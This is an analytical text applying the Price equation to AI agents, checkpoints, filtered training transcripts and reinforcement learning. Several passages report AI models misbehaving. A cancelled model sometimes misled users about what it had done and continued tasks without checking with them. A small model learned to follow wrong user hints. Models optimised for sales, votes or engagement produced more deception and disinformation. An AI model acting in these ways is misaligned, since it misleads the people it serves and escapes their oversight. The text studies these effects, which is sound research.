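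The unit was the server, and its trait was the fraction of its rules that belonged to a given type. A server's fitness was its growth in active membership relative to other servers, which is the closest published analogue to counting an agent's distinct users. The average trait was weighted by membership, so the average for administrative rules rose if servers with many such rules attracted players or if administrators installed more of them. The time step was one month because the median server lasted nine weeks.

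They plotted one point for each of 23 dates and fitted a line for each type of rule, rather than computing the covariance directly. The slope measured selection and the intercept measured everything else. Administrative rules had a slope of 0.117 and a negative intercept, meaning that servers with more of these rules tended to grow while other forces made the rules rarer. Information rules, which help administrators pass information to players, had a slope of 0.147 with weaker statistical support. For communication and economic rules, neither the slope nor the intercept differed significantly from zero.

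The researchers acknowledge that the covariance does not establish the direction of causation. Administrative rules may attract players, or a growing server may need more administration. They also call everything outside selection "stochastic", although it includes deliberate choices by administrators.

A more specific weakness of their derivation is that it assumes a server's growth is unrelated to changes in its rules, which lets them replace the fitness-weighted average of those changes with a plain one. This drops what economists call the cross term, which accounted for more than a third of productivity growth in the American factory data weighted by output. The fitted line also assumes that the strength of selection stays the same for two years, but their second model, which allows good and bad periods, indicates that the benefit of information rules varied over time.

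Zhong and colleagues removed from their sample about 220,000 servers that were disconnected throughout, about 70,000 that did not survive for a month and about 75,000 with incomplete records. They report 14,859 remaining servers in one place and 13,859 in another. Excluding servers that died within a month removes the clearest failures, so the estimate would miss the effect of any type of rule that made servers fail quickly. A similar cut-off would distort the results far more in a log of AI agents, many of which finish their work and stop within minutes.

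## Retained checkpoints and descendant counts as fitness

Deployment share measures how much people use a model, but developers also make new models by training saved checkpoints further. An analyst can therefore define a checkpoint's fitness by whether its developer keeps it and how many later models the developer builds from it. This is closer to the biological meaning of fitness than a count of tokens is, because the descendants are themselves models with traits that the analyst can score. The two measures can rank models differently. For example, a popular model may have no successors because its developer built all the models it sells a year later from a checkpoint that no customer ever used.

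### Survival, children and lines of descent

Suppose a developer has two checkpoints in January, P and Q. By March it has trained three new models from P and one from Q, and has deleted Q. By June it has trained five more models from Q's child and none from P's children. Only P and its descendants write notes for their teammates, so half of the models in January are note-writers.

| Fitness measure | P | Q | Note-writers among the models counted |
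|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to June | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Direct children | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| All descendants by June | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Everything in storage in June | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Survival and child counts suggest selection for note-writing, while the size of the whole lineage suggests selection against it. Only the count of everything in storage matches the list of models the developer has in June. That count treats P, which still exists, as its own descendant.

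Survival is the easiest of these to record, but it is a weak measure of fitness when storage is cheap and developers keep most of what they train. It does identify the checkpoints that could still have children, since a developer can return to an old file years later. Descendant counts depend on what the developer saves. Training software usually saves its state at intervals, and if one run saves a hundred times, the first save has 99 descendants although the developer has made only one model. An analyst can avoid this inflation by counting only the versions that the developer finished and tested.

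### The time horizon

The time horizon is the length of time between the list of ancestors and the list of descendants. In March, the developer has P, P's three children and Q's child in storage, and 80% of them write notes. In June, 40% of the stored checkpoints do. Compared with the January list, the March list shows selection for note-writing, but the June list shows selection against it.

The horizon also affects how the Price equation divides a change between selection and transmission. Suppose Q's child takes up note-writing during its training and passes the habit to its own five children. All ten models in storage in June then write notes, so the share of models that write notes has risen by 0.5 since January. Over a single step from January to June, the selection term is −0.1 and the transmission term is +0.6. If the period is split at March, selection contributes +0.3 and transmission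 +0.2, all before March, because every model writes notes from then on. The single step gives a negative selection term because it counts all six descendants as offspring of Q, which did not write notes. Five of the six are children of Q's child, which did.

The forecast for the eight agents applies the rule w = −z + 4Z to later months and shows the same sensitivity. Its fractional copy counts are averages. An agent "survives" here if it has at least one copy after a month.

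| Fitness measure | Between teams | Within teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for one month | +0.036 | −0.107 | −0.071 |
| Copies after one month | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Copies after two months | +0.250 | −0.194 | +0.056 |
| Copies after three months | +0.250 | −0.343 | −0.093 |

After three months, A4, the only agent in team A that doesn't write notes, has about 18 copies in its line, while each of its teammates has about 4. But the rule gives a team 3Z copies per member, so a team shrinks once fewer than a third of its members write notes. If we treat negative counts as zero, team A grows to about 37 copies in the fourth month, loses its last note-writer in the fifth and gets no copies in the sixth. A4 is therefore by far the fittest agent at three months, but every agent has a fitness of zero at six months.

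An operator needs a short horizon to learn which agents will handle next month's work and a long one to learn which habits will persist through several rounds of replacement. Either way, all ancestors need the same amount of time to leave descendants. A checkpoint saved last week has no children yet, so pooling it with year-old checkpoints will make the traits of new models look unfit.

### An archive of self-modifying agents

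Experiments in which coding agents rewrite their own code produce unusually complete records of descent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that saves each new version of an agent with a link to its parent. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version uses tests on coding problems instead of a proof. The unit of descent is a version of the agent's code, including its tools and workflow, while the weights of the underlying language model stay fixed.

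The run starts with an archive of one agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a child. The child then takes the tests. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. An agent's chance of being picked as a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has, and it never falls to zero.

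After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The gains carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best descendant 59.5%. A line of code versions can therefore continue and keep its advantages after an operator replaces the weights.

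In this archive, survival only separates working agents from broken ones. Child counts vary more, but the parent-selection rule largely determines them. A Price equation with children as fitness and test score as the trait would tend to show selection for high scores, because the researchers built that preference into the rule. Lineage size is more informative than child count, since it also depends on how well the descendants do.

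In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent at rounds 4 and 56. A system that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage at round 4. Elsewhere in the tree, agent 24 introduced a change that many later agents built on. Zhang and colleagues ran a variant that kept no archive and always modified the latest working version. It did worse because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

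The Darwin Gödel Machine's parent-selection rule assumes that an agent that scores well on coding tests will also be good at improving itself, since changing its own code is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that gains compound only as long as agents that code better are also better at modifying themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for the next change, and the agents cannot alter it. The Hyperagents system lets agents edit that procedure too.

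Some agents change without leaving separate versions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Such an agent's descendant count depends on how often somebody saves its code.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper whose first version appeared in October 2025, tested whether an agent's own score predicts how well its descendants will do. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search. Nobody can know this value during the search, so their system estimates it by pooling test results:

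estimate = tests passed by the whole clade ÷ tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent X passes 20 of 50 tests and its only child passes 30 of 50. Agent Y passes 25 of 50 and its only child passes 15 of 50. The Darwin rule favours Y as a parent because Y's own score is 50% and X's is 40%. The Huxley estimate is 50% for X and 40% for Y, so it favours X.

To choose the next parent, the Huxley system makes a random draw for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for clades with fewer tests, so their agents still have a chance of being chosen. The system also treats testing and reproduction as separate decisions, so it can stop testing a weak new agent and return to an older one.

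After the searches had finished, Wang and colleagues compared their own system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving coding agent that relies on its own benchmark performance. For each agent, they took the highest pass rate among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then correlated that rate with the measure each system uses to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

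| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks: weighted, unweighted | Polyglot: weighted, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.274, 0.274 |
| Darwin | 0.285, 0.406 | 0.383, 0.357 |
| Huxley | 0.778, 0.512 | 0.626, 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to estimates that rest on more tests. Their squares give the share of variation that each measure accounts for. This share is between 8% and 20% for the two systems guided by an agent's own performance, while for the pooled estimate it is 61% on SWE-bench and 39% on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the pooled estimate, so it predicts the best branch of a family from the other branches.

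The evidence has some weaknesses. On SWE-bench, the unweighted advantage over SICA is small (0.512 against 0.444). The target is also a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of descendants even if they are no better on average. The Huxley system gives more children to agents whose clades do well, which could strengthen its own correlation.

Starting from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley system reached 56.7%, the Darwin system 53.3% and SICA 50%. Huxley's lead over Darwin is only two tasks, but it used 517 hours of allocated processor time where Darwin used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley system raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

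In the Price equation, the pooled pass rate resembles z′, the average trait of an ancestor's descendants, rather than fitness, w, although the pooled rate also includes the ancestor. A clade of two excellent agents therefore scores higher than a clade of fifty mediocre ones. The weak correlations for an agent's own score concern inheritance, because they show that a good score poorly predicts the best score later in the line. The pooled rate affects w only because the system uses it to decide which agents have children. An analyst of a developer's checkpoints should record the number of descendants and their quality separately, because a developer may build many models from a checkpoint for reasons other than quality.

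### Traits that spread at first and fail later

In the example of the eight agents, not writing notes is an advantage inside a team until the whole team collapses. Viruses face a similar conflict, because a mutation that makes a virus multiply faster inside a patient can also make it less likely to reach the next one, for instance by making the patient too ill to meet people. Bonetti Franceschi and Volz proposed a way to find such mutations in a phylogeny (a tree of ancestry) and applied it to the virus that causes Covid-19. Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, adapted the method to digital populations and tested it on simulated epidemics where they knew the right answer.

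The method counts how many separate times a mutation arises and succeeds well enough to appear in the tree, then compares that count with the number expected by chance, using other mutations as the baseline. It also tests whether the clade that starts at each of those origins is smaller and shorter-lived than expected. A mutation under conflicting selection should appear unusually often, but its lines of descent should die out early.

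The original method compared each clade with its sister, the nearest branch that isn't its ancestor. Moreno and colleagues found this too noisy for small populations, so they ranked each clade against clades founded by other mutations and checked whether the average rank fell below the 50th percentile. When they pooled clades of all ages, the test often gave false positives. They got better results by comparing only clades that began in the same month, which also removes the advantage older checkpoints have over newer ones.

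Each simulation covered 650 days in a population of 200,000 or 1.2 million people. In the cases with a real conflict, the mutation sped up growth inside a patient and reduced spread between patients, by a factor of 2, 1.3 or 1.1. In the control cases, the mutation either had no effect or only sped up growth inside a patient. The table gives the results of the test of clade size and duration.

| Simulated epidemic | Conflict detected at factor 2 | Conflict detected at smaller factors | False alarms |
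|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 people | 5 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| 1.2 million people | – | all 5 at 1.3, none at 1.1 | 0 of 10 |
| 1.2 million, with vaccines and public health rules | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Several competing strains | reliably | 4 of 10 | 2 of 20 |

The test of how often a mutation arises detected every advantage of 1.3 or more and none of 1.1, with no false alarms. The method therefore finds strong conflicts reliably, but moderate ones only with a lot of data. Many of the control runs had fewer than about 30 separate origins of the mutation, too few for reliable statistics, so their low rate of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. Moreno and colleagues describe the results as circumstantial and recommend follow-up experiments that remove the mutation.

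To use the method on AI agents, an analyst would need an ancestry tree and many independent origins of the same trait. A developer probably has too few large models for this. Prompts and memory files are more promising, because an operator may have thousands of them and agents in many teams may separately drop the habit of writing notes. The analyst would check whether agents drop the habit more often than they make other changes, and whether the resulting lines are smaller than those that follow other changes made in the same month. If A4's case were the only one, the method could not distinguish a pattern from an accident.

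### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model sometimes misled users about what it had done or continued a task without checking with them. The same article reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse Astra's base model to build future GPT-6 models. A base model is the checkpoint after the first, largest stage of training, before the developer trains it to behave as an assistant.

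GPT-6.1 Astra's public deployment share is therefore zero, although OpenAI's staff used it in tests. The descendant count depends on which checkpoint we treat as the unit. If OpenAI trains three new models from the same base, the base has four children, including GPT-6.1 Astra, while GPT-6.1 Astra has three siblings and no children.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access. Over a two-month horizon, every checkpoint would therefore have fewer children than usual, whatever its traits.

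Neither the Bloomberg report nor IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says which base model OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK calls GPT-6 Astra its predecessor, but that means the previous model on sale, which need not be the parent. Version numbers don't identify the parent either, because "6.1" covers both a model that OpenAI withheld and GPT-6.1 Sol, a separate model for everyday work whose prices IBTimes UK mentions.

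If the later stages of training caused GPT-6.1 Astra to mislead users, the behaviour that led to its cancellation, the trait could disappear with that model while the base model continued to have descendants. If the cause lies in the base model, every model trained from it could inherit the problem, and a record of public releases would not show the ancestor it came from.

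## Selection into training as fitness

Developers train new models partly on text that earlier agents wrote, so an agent may pass on habits through its transcripts, the written records of its runs, even if nobody copies its weights. A filter may select some finished transcripts as training data. Or the developer may use reinforcement learning, in which a model answers training prompts, a program scores the answers, and each update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither method produces copies of the agent to count, so each needs its own definition of fitness.

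### Transcripts as parents

When a filter chooses the training data, we can define a transcript's fitness as its share of influence on the next model. An agent's fitness is the sum over its transcripts, so an agent that supplies a fifth of the influence has a fitness of one fifth of a descendant. Mann repeats an analogous example from Price, in which a chemist mixes solutions from a row of flasks and pours more from the stronger ones, so the mixture is stronger than the average flask. The volume poured from each flask gives its share of the mixture. For a training set, the analyst has to find a quantity that corresponds to volume.

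The simplest candidate measure of fitness is the number of transcripts that a training filter keeps. Suppose the filter processes a month of work by the eight agents in teams A and B.

| Agent | Writes notes (z) | Transcripts kept (w) |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 4 each |
| A4 | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 4 |
| B2, B3, B4 | 0 | 1 each |

The filter keeps 21 transcripts, so mean fitness w̄ is 2.625. Team A has W = 3.5 and team B has W = 1.75, so Cov(W, Z) is 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.219. Dividing by w̄ gives a between-team term of +0.083. The covariances inside the teams are 0.375 and 0.5625, and their average of 0.469 gives a within-team term of +0.179. The total of +0.262 matches a direct count, in which note-writers' share rises from 50% to 76% (16 of the 21 transcripts). In contextual analysis, the individual effect is +0.238 and the team effect is +0.024.

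The within-team term was −0.125 when we counted copies, but it changes sign when we count kept transcripts instead, because the agents with the most copies are not the ones with the most kept transcripts. A4 left more copies than any other agent, but the filter keeps half as many of its transcripts as of each teammate's. B1 left no copies but supplies as much training data as any of the eight agents, so an operator could retire B1 and still pass on its habits to the next model.

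### From the training set to the model

The total of +0.262 is the change in the training set, and training can change the trait further. Suppose the new model writes notes on 65% of its tasks. All eight agents are its parents, so each has the same descendant trait, z′ = 0.65. Δz is therefore −0.35 for each note-writer and +0.65 for each of the others. The average of these values, weighted by transcripts kept, is −0.112, which is the transmission term. Selection and transmission together give +0.15, the rise from 0.5 to 0.65.

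Researchers who study culture met the problem of fractional parents earlier, because people learn from relatives, teachers and friends at once. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden, André and colleagues, 2014) adapts the Price equation to this case by replacing offspring with influence on learners. If the shares of influence on each learner add up to one, a teacher who supplies a quarter of what ten pupils learn has a cultural fitness of 2.5. The teacher's z′ is the average trait of those pupils, weighted by the teacher's share in each. Every pupil then counts once in total, and the Price equation still holds.

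That scheme still assumes that every descendant has some parent in the old population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, allow any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including none, and recover the Price equation as a special case. Let c be the number of links that lead from an ancestor, d the number that lead to a descendant, and y a descendant's own trait. Let D be the average, over all links, of the descendant's trait minus the ancestor's. Then:

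Δz̄ = Cov(c/c̄, z) + D − Cov(d/d̄, y)

The last term corrects for descendants that have more links than others, since D would otherwise overweight them. If every descendant has one link, this term is zero and the other two terms are those of the Price equation.

Suppose the operator also buys a model from another company, and that model writes notes on 25% of its tasks. The two new models average 0.45, a change of −0.05. If links are counted only as present or absent, each agent has one link to the trained model and the purchased model has none. The three parts are then 0, +0.15 and −0.20. If the analyst weights each link by the number of transcripts kept, the parts become +0.262, −0.112 and −0.20. Unweighted links handle the purchased model correctly but miss all selection among the eight agents, because an agent with one kept transcript counts as much as an agent with four.

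### Logged quantities and influence

A developer's training pipeline can record which transcripts passed the filter, how many tokens they contain, and the sampling weight, which sets how often training draws on each source. Each quantity gives a different measure of fitness for the same 21 transcripts.

| What the analyst counts | Between teams | Within teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts kept | +0.083 | +0.179 | +0.262 |
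| Tokens kept, if note-writers' transcripts are half as long again | +0.095 | +0.233 | +0.328 |
| Sampling weight, if each team gets half of the training | 0 | +0.214 | +0.214 |
| Transcripts kept, if team A wrote twice as many and each written transcript counts once at the start | 0 | +0.179 | +0.179 |
| Transcripts kept, if the twelve from A1 to A3 are near-copies worth four | −0.019 | +0.135 | +0.115 |

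Equal sampling weights impose soft selection, because each team gets a fixed share of the training regardless of the quality of its transcripts. In the fourth row, the filter keeps the same fraction of each team's transcripts, since team A wrote two thirds of all the transcripts and two thirds of those kept. The between-team term of +0.083 in the first row would then have come from how much each team wrote.

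Near-copies are harder to handle because the influence of each one depends on what else is in the training data. To measure A1's influence, a developer would have to retrain the model without A1's transcripts and compare the two models, which is rarely practical for a large model. Even then, the separate influences might not sum to the joint influence. If A1, A2 and A3 wrote nearly the same thing, removing any one of them changes the model little, but removing all three may change it a great deal. The analyst needs a rule for dividing the joint credit so that the shares sum to one.

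A transcript's influence can also differ from trait to trait. It may strongly affect how a model writes code but hardly affect whether the model leaves notes. A transcript's token count doesn't capture this difference, and may include long tool results that the developer never trains the model to predict. The checkpoint that training starts from is also a parent, and often has more influence than all the transcripts together.

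Influence weights have to come from something other than the trait under study, such as sampling weights or retraining. The new model writes notes on 65% of its tasks. If an analyst therefore credited the note-writers with 65% of the influence and the others with 35%, the selection term would be +0.15 and the transmission term exactly zero, whatever happened in training. Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, report an objection of this kind from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. He argued that if influence depends on whether the learner is likely to acquire the ancestor's trait, the models of El Mouden and colleagues and others don't separate selection from transmission. Baravalle and Luque accept the difficulty but regard it as mainly a problem of measurement, which they set aside because they are asking whether the theory can represent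 the causes of cultural change. An analyst of logs can't set it aside, because both terms are calculated from the influence weights.

Baravalle and Luque also assign a process to transmission if it changes the content of a cultural item, and to selection if it only changes how common the item is. A filter that discards whole transcripts therefore counts as selection. If the developer adds a clean-up step that deletes every note to a teammate from the 21 kept transcripts, selection is still +0.262, but transmission is now −0.762, and the share of transcripts with notes falls to zero. Baravalle and Luque concede that such classifications are partly conventional. If the unit were the paragraph rather than the transcript, deleting notes would count as selection.

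### Traits the data doesn't show

An analyst who reads the kept transcripts may find no sign of a trait that the next model acquires from them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to display a trait, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then generates material unrelated to the trait, such as continuations of number sequences. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes takes on the trait, and may name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

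Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. They also showed it in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later showed it in Gemma-3-4B-it.

In these experiments, the trait began in the teacher's prompt and ended in the student's weights. A log of only the training text would not show this. Suppose the 21 kept transcripts contained nothing but calculations, and the next model wrote notes on 65% of its tasks. An analyst who scores the transcripts gives all of them 0 and attributes the whole rise to transmission. An analyst who scores the agents that wrote them still gets +0.262 of selection and −0.112 of transmission, and can see that the filter favoured note-writers.

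It is less clear how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models. If the attribution is right, two developers who train on the same transcripts with different methods could pass on different traits, so an analyst would need to log the training method as well as the data.

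### Responses as the population

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of a model's responses, which makes fitness easier to define. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat every possible prompt-response pair as a member of the population. A pair's share of the population is the probability that the prompt comes up and the model gives that response. Its fitness, ω, is its share after a weight update divided by its share before. If an update raises the probability of a response to a given prompt from 2% to 3%, the pair has a fitness of 1.5.

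Let s be the trait score of a pair and T the average score, weighted by probability. Let Δs be the change in a pair's score over the update. The average of ω is exactly 1 because the probabilities sum to one both before and after, so the Price equation becomes:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

This form requires that the old model could have produced every response the new model can, which rules out entrants. A language model normally gives every string a nonzero probability, so the condition is easy to meet in principle.

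Suppose a model answers a question correctly and adds a note 30% of the time, answers correctly without a note 30% of the time, and answers wrongly without a note 40% of the time. The developer rewards only correct answers, and an update changes these probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%. Fitness, the ratio of the new probability to the old, is 4/3 for both kinds of correct answer and 1/2 for the wrong answer. Note-writing rises from 30% to 40% even though the reward did not depend on notes, and the covariance between fitness and note-writing accounts for the whole rise.

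Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. They compare it to an experiment begun in 1959 by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

The first test of the equation used a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality score, and the experimenters chose the trait's correlation with that score. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread if the correlation was positive and declined if it was negative. When no response had the trait at the start, it couldn't spread, however strong the correlation.

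If we treat each prompt as a group, this definition gives its responses an average fitness of exactly 1, because their probabilities sum to one before and after the update. The between-group term is therefore zero, and all selection is within prompts. If team A's and team B's agents ran on the same model and differed only in the prompts they received, training could make note-writing more common in both teams, but by this measure neither team would gain on the other unless somebody changed how many of the prompts came from each.

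### Following a wrong hint

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model, using a trait they could read from its responses. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Most prompts contained a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the training hints were right (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time) and added a condition with no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. They repeated every condition three times.

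Their measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, is designed to separate following a hint from being wrong. They showed the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a different incorrect hint each time. The score is how often the model chose the first wrong option when the hint recommended it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint recommended the other. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

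To estimate fitness, they sampled responses from the model before an update and calculated how likely the updated model was to produce the same text. They computed the covariance for each of the two hints, took the difference, and summed it over the updates. Every five updates, they also measured sycophancy directly on fresh responses.

Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. For models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, the measure of hint-following ended near zero. In every condition, the final Price estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change.

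Because the equation is an identity, the close match shows only that about 1,000 sampled responses per hint are enough to estimate its terms. The jump between 25% and 50% is more informative. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing, but copying one that is right 50% of the time earns twice as much. Following hints was therefore a good way to earn reward in the runs where it spread, so it was more a shortcut than a passenger like the foxes' ears.

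Soubki and colleagues' other biological example has the same ambiguity. They cite an experiment in which male widowbirds with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, yet they present the long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. The covariance is the same whether a trait earns reward or merely occurs alongside something that does. To tell the two apart, a developer could change the hints so that copying no longer earns reward and see whether the copying persists.

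### Features inside the model

The transmission term was zero in the hint experiment because a fixed response to a fixed prompt has the same score whichever checkpoint produced it. When a trait is measured inside the model, the same text can receive a different score after an update, because the model may represent the same concept by a different pattern of activity.

Soubki and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tracked 15 of the 32,768 features at layer 12 of 24. At the start, five of these had the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five were roughly uncorrelated. A response's score for a feature was that feature's highest activation anywhere in the response.

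In the main version, they made the transmission term zero by training only the layers after layer 12. A given text therefore produced the same activity at layer 12 throughout the 20 updates, so a feature's average could change only because the model gave different responses. Over three runs, the predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02 (a slope of 1 means the predictions were the right size on average). These figures cover only the ten features that began with a clear correlation with reward. Most of the change in these features was over after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

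Soubki and colleagues then repeated the experiment with all layers free to change. The Price estimate still tracked the measured changes when it included transmission. The average size of the transmission term was 55% of the average size of the measured change for the five positively correlated features, but only 2% for the five negatively correlated ones.

Between the start and the third update, the average activation of feature 27505 fell by about 0.05 in all three runs. Selection raised it by about 0.10 because responses that activated the feature became more common, but changes in how the model represented the same text lowered it by about 0.15. A developer who watched only the average would wrongly conclude that training selected against the feature.

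### When the scoring method changes

The same problem can arise in logs even when no one looks inside a model, because operators often use another model to score transcripts. If operators replace the scoring model from one month to the next, identical text may receive different scores.

Suppose the old scorer counts only written notes, and a new one also counts direct messages, which A4 sends. If an analyst scores the eight agents with the old scorer and the 21 kept transcripts with the new one, the measured share of note-writers rises from 0.5 to 0.857. The equation divides this rise into +0.262 of selection and +0.095 of transmission, but the transmission comes entirely from the change of scorer. If the analyst uses the new scorer for both the agents and the transcripts, the share rises from 0.625 to 0.857, and selection accounts for all of the rise.

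In the experiment with all layers free to change, Soubki and colleagues ran the same responses through both checkpoints and compared the scores, so any difference had to come from the model's representation and not from the text. An operator could detect drift in a scorer the same way, by keeping a fixed set of old transcripts and scoring them again whenever the scorer changes. This measures drift but doesn't show which scorer is better. If the trait's meaning has shifted, for example because agents have started leaving notes in a new format, the new scorer may be more accurate.

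### Limits of the probability ratio

To calculate ω, an analyst needs the model's probabilities for the same text before and after an update. An operator's transcripts don't include a later checkpoint's probabilities, so someone must keep both checkpoints and run the old text through them. An operator that rents a model from another company usually can't do this.

The gap between checkpoints also has to be small. When a model changes a lot, a few sampled responses can have very large ratios while the rest have ratios near zero. Soubki and colleagues report the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. In the version with all layers free, the first comparison spanned three updates, and its 512 responses had an effective sample size between 6 and 12. The average of ω should have been 1, but in one run it was 0.26.

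They therefore checked that comparison with fresh responses from both checkpoints. The opposing signs for feature 27505 held up in every run, but some other estimates did not. For one control feature in the third run, the ratio method gave a selection term of +0.009, while the fresh responses gave −0.042. Two public releases of a model, months apart, may differ by thousands of updates, which would make a ratio estimate between them nearly useless. Checking fresh responses is the better method in that case, but it requires access to both models.

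Soubki and colleagues also note that the equation can't forecast an update before it happens, because ω depends on the updated model. They add that freezing the layers where a developer measures a trait may be impractical in real training, and that a fixed measure of an internal concept may need recalibration as the model changes. They propose subtracting a penalty for an undesirable trait from the reward, but they have not tested this. Their language models are tiny by current standards, and the longest run on any of them had 100 updates.

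### Training for an audience's approval

The reward in the hint experiment was correct, but developers may also train models on whether people buy, vote or click, which makes the reward depend on the audience's judgement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models for success in three simulated competitions and measured how their behaviour changed.

| Competition | Gain in success | Accompanying change |
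|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The deception emerged even when the researchers explicitly instructed the models to remain truthful.

These results are consistent with hitchhiking, but they can't be put into the Price equation because they give only percentage increases, and the equation requires a trait's share of responses before and after training. A rise of 188.6% could mean that disinformation went from 1% of posts to 2.9%, a change of +0.019, or from 10% to 28.9%, a change of +0.189. The results also don't show whether disinformation itself won engagement or came along with a livelier style that did. A developer who penalized false claims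 would lose some of the 7.5% gain in the first case but could keep most of it in the second.

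## Inheritance: who descends from whom, and what is passed on

Every fitness count credits each descendant to an ancestor, so a mistake about descent makes the count wrong. Inheritance has two parts: parentage, which is the link between a descendant and the agent, prompt or checkpoint it came from, and resemblance, which is how closely the descendant matches its parent in a trait. If one of A4's copies starts to write notes, A4 is still its parent, although the two now differ in that trait. B2 and B3 have the same trait, but neither descends from the other. In the Price equation, parentage determines w and resemblance determines Δz.

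### What counts as a descendant

Suppose the eight agents in teams A and B run for a month without being copied. Halfway through, the operator changes the prompts of A4 and B2, and both start writing notes. Six of the eight agents then write notes, so the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Whether that rise counts as selection or transmission depends on the unit and on where the new prompts came from.

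| Unit | Selection | Transmission | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agent, which is its own descendant | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Prompt, if the new text is an edit of the old | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Prompt, if the new text is a copy of A1's | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt, if the operator wrote the new text from scratch | +0.167 | 0 | +0.083 |

In the first row, no agent died and two changed. In the third, the prompts of A4 and B2 died without descendants, while A1's prompt left three descendants. In the fourth, the same two prompts died, which raised the share of note-writers among the remaining six to two thirds. The two new prompts in that row are entrants.

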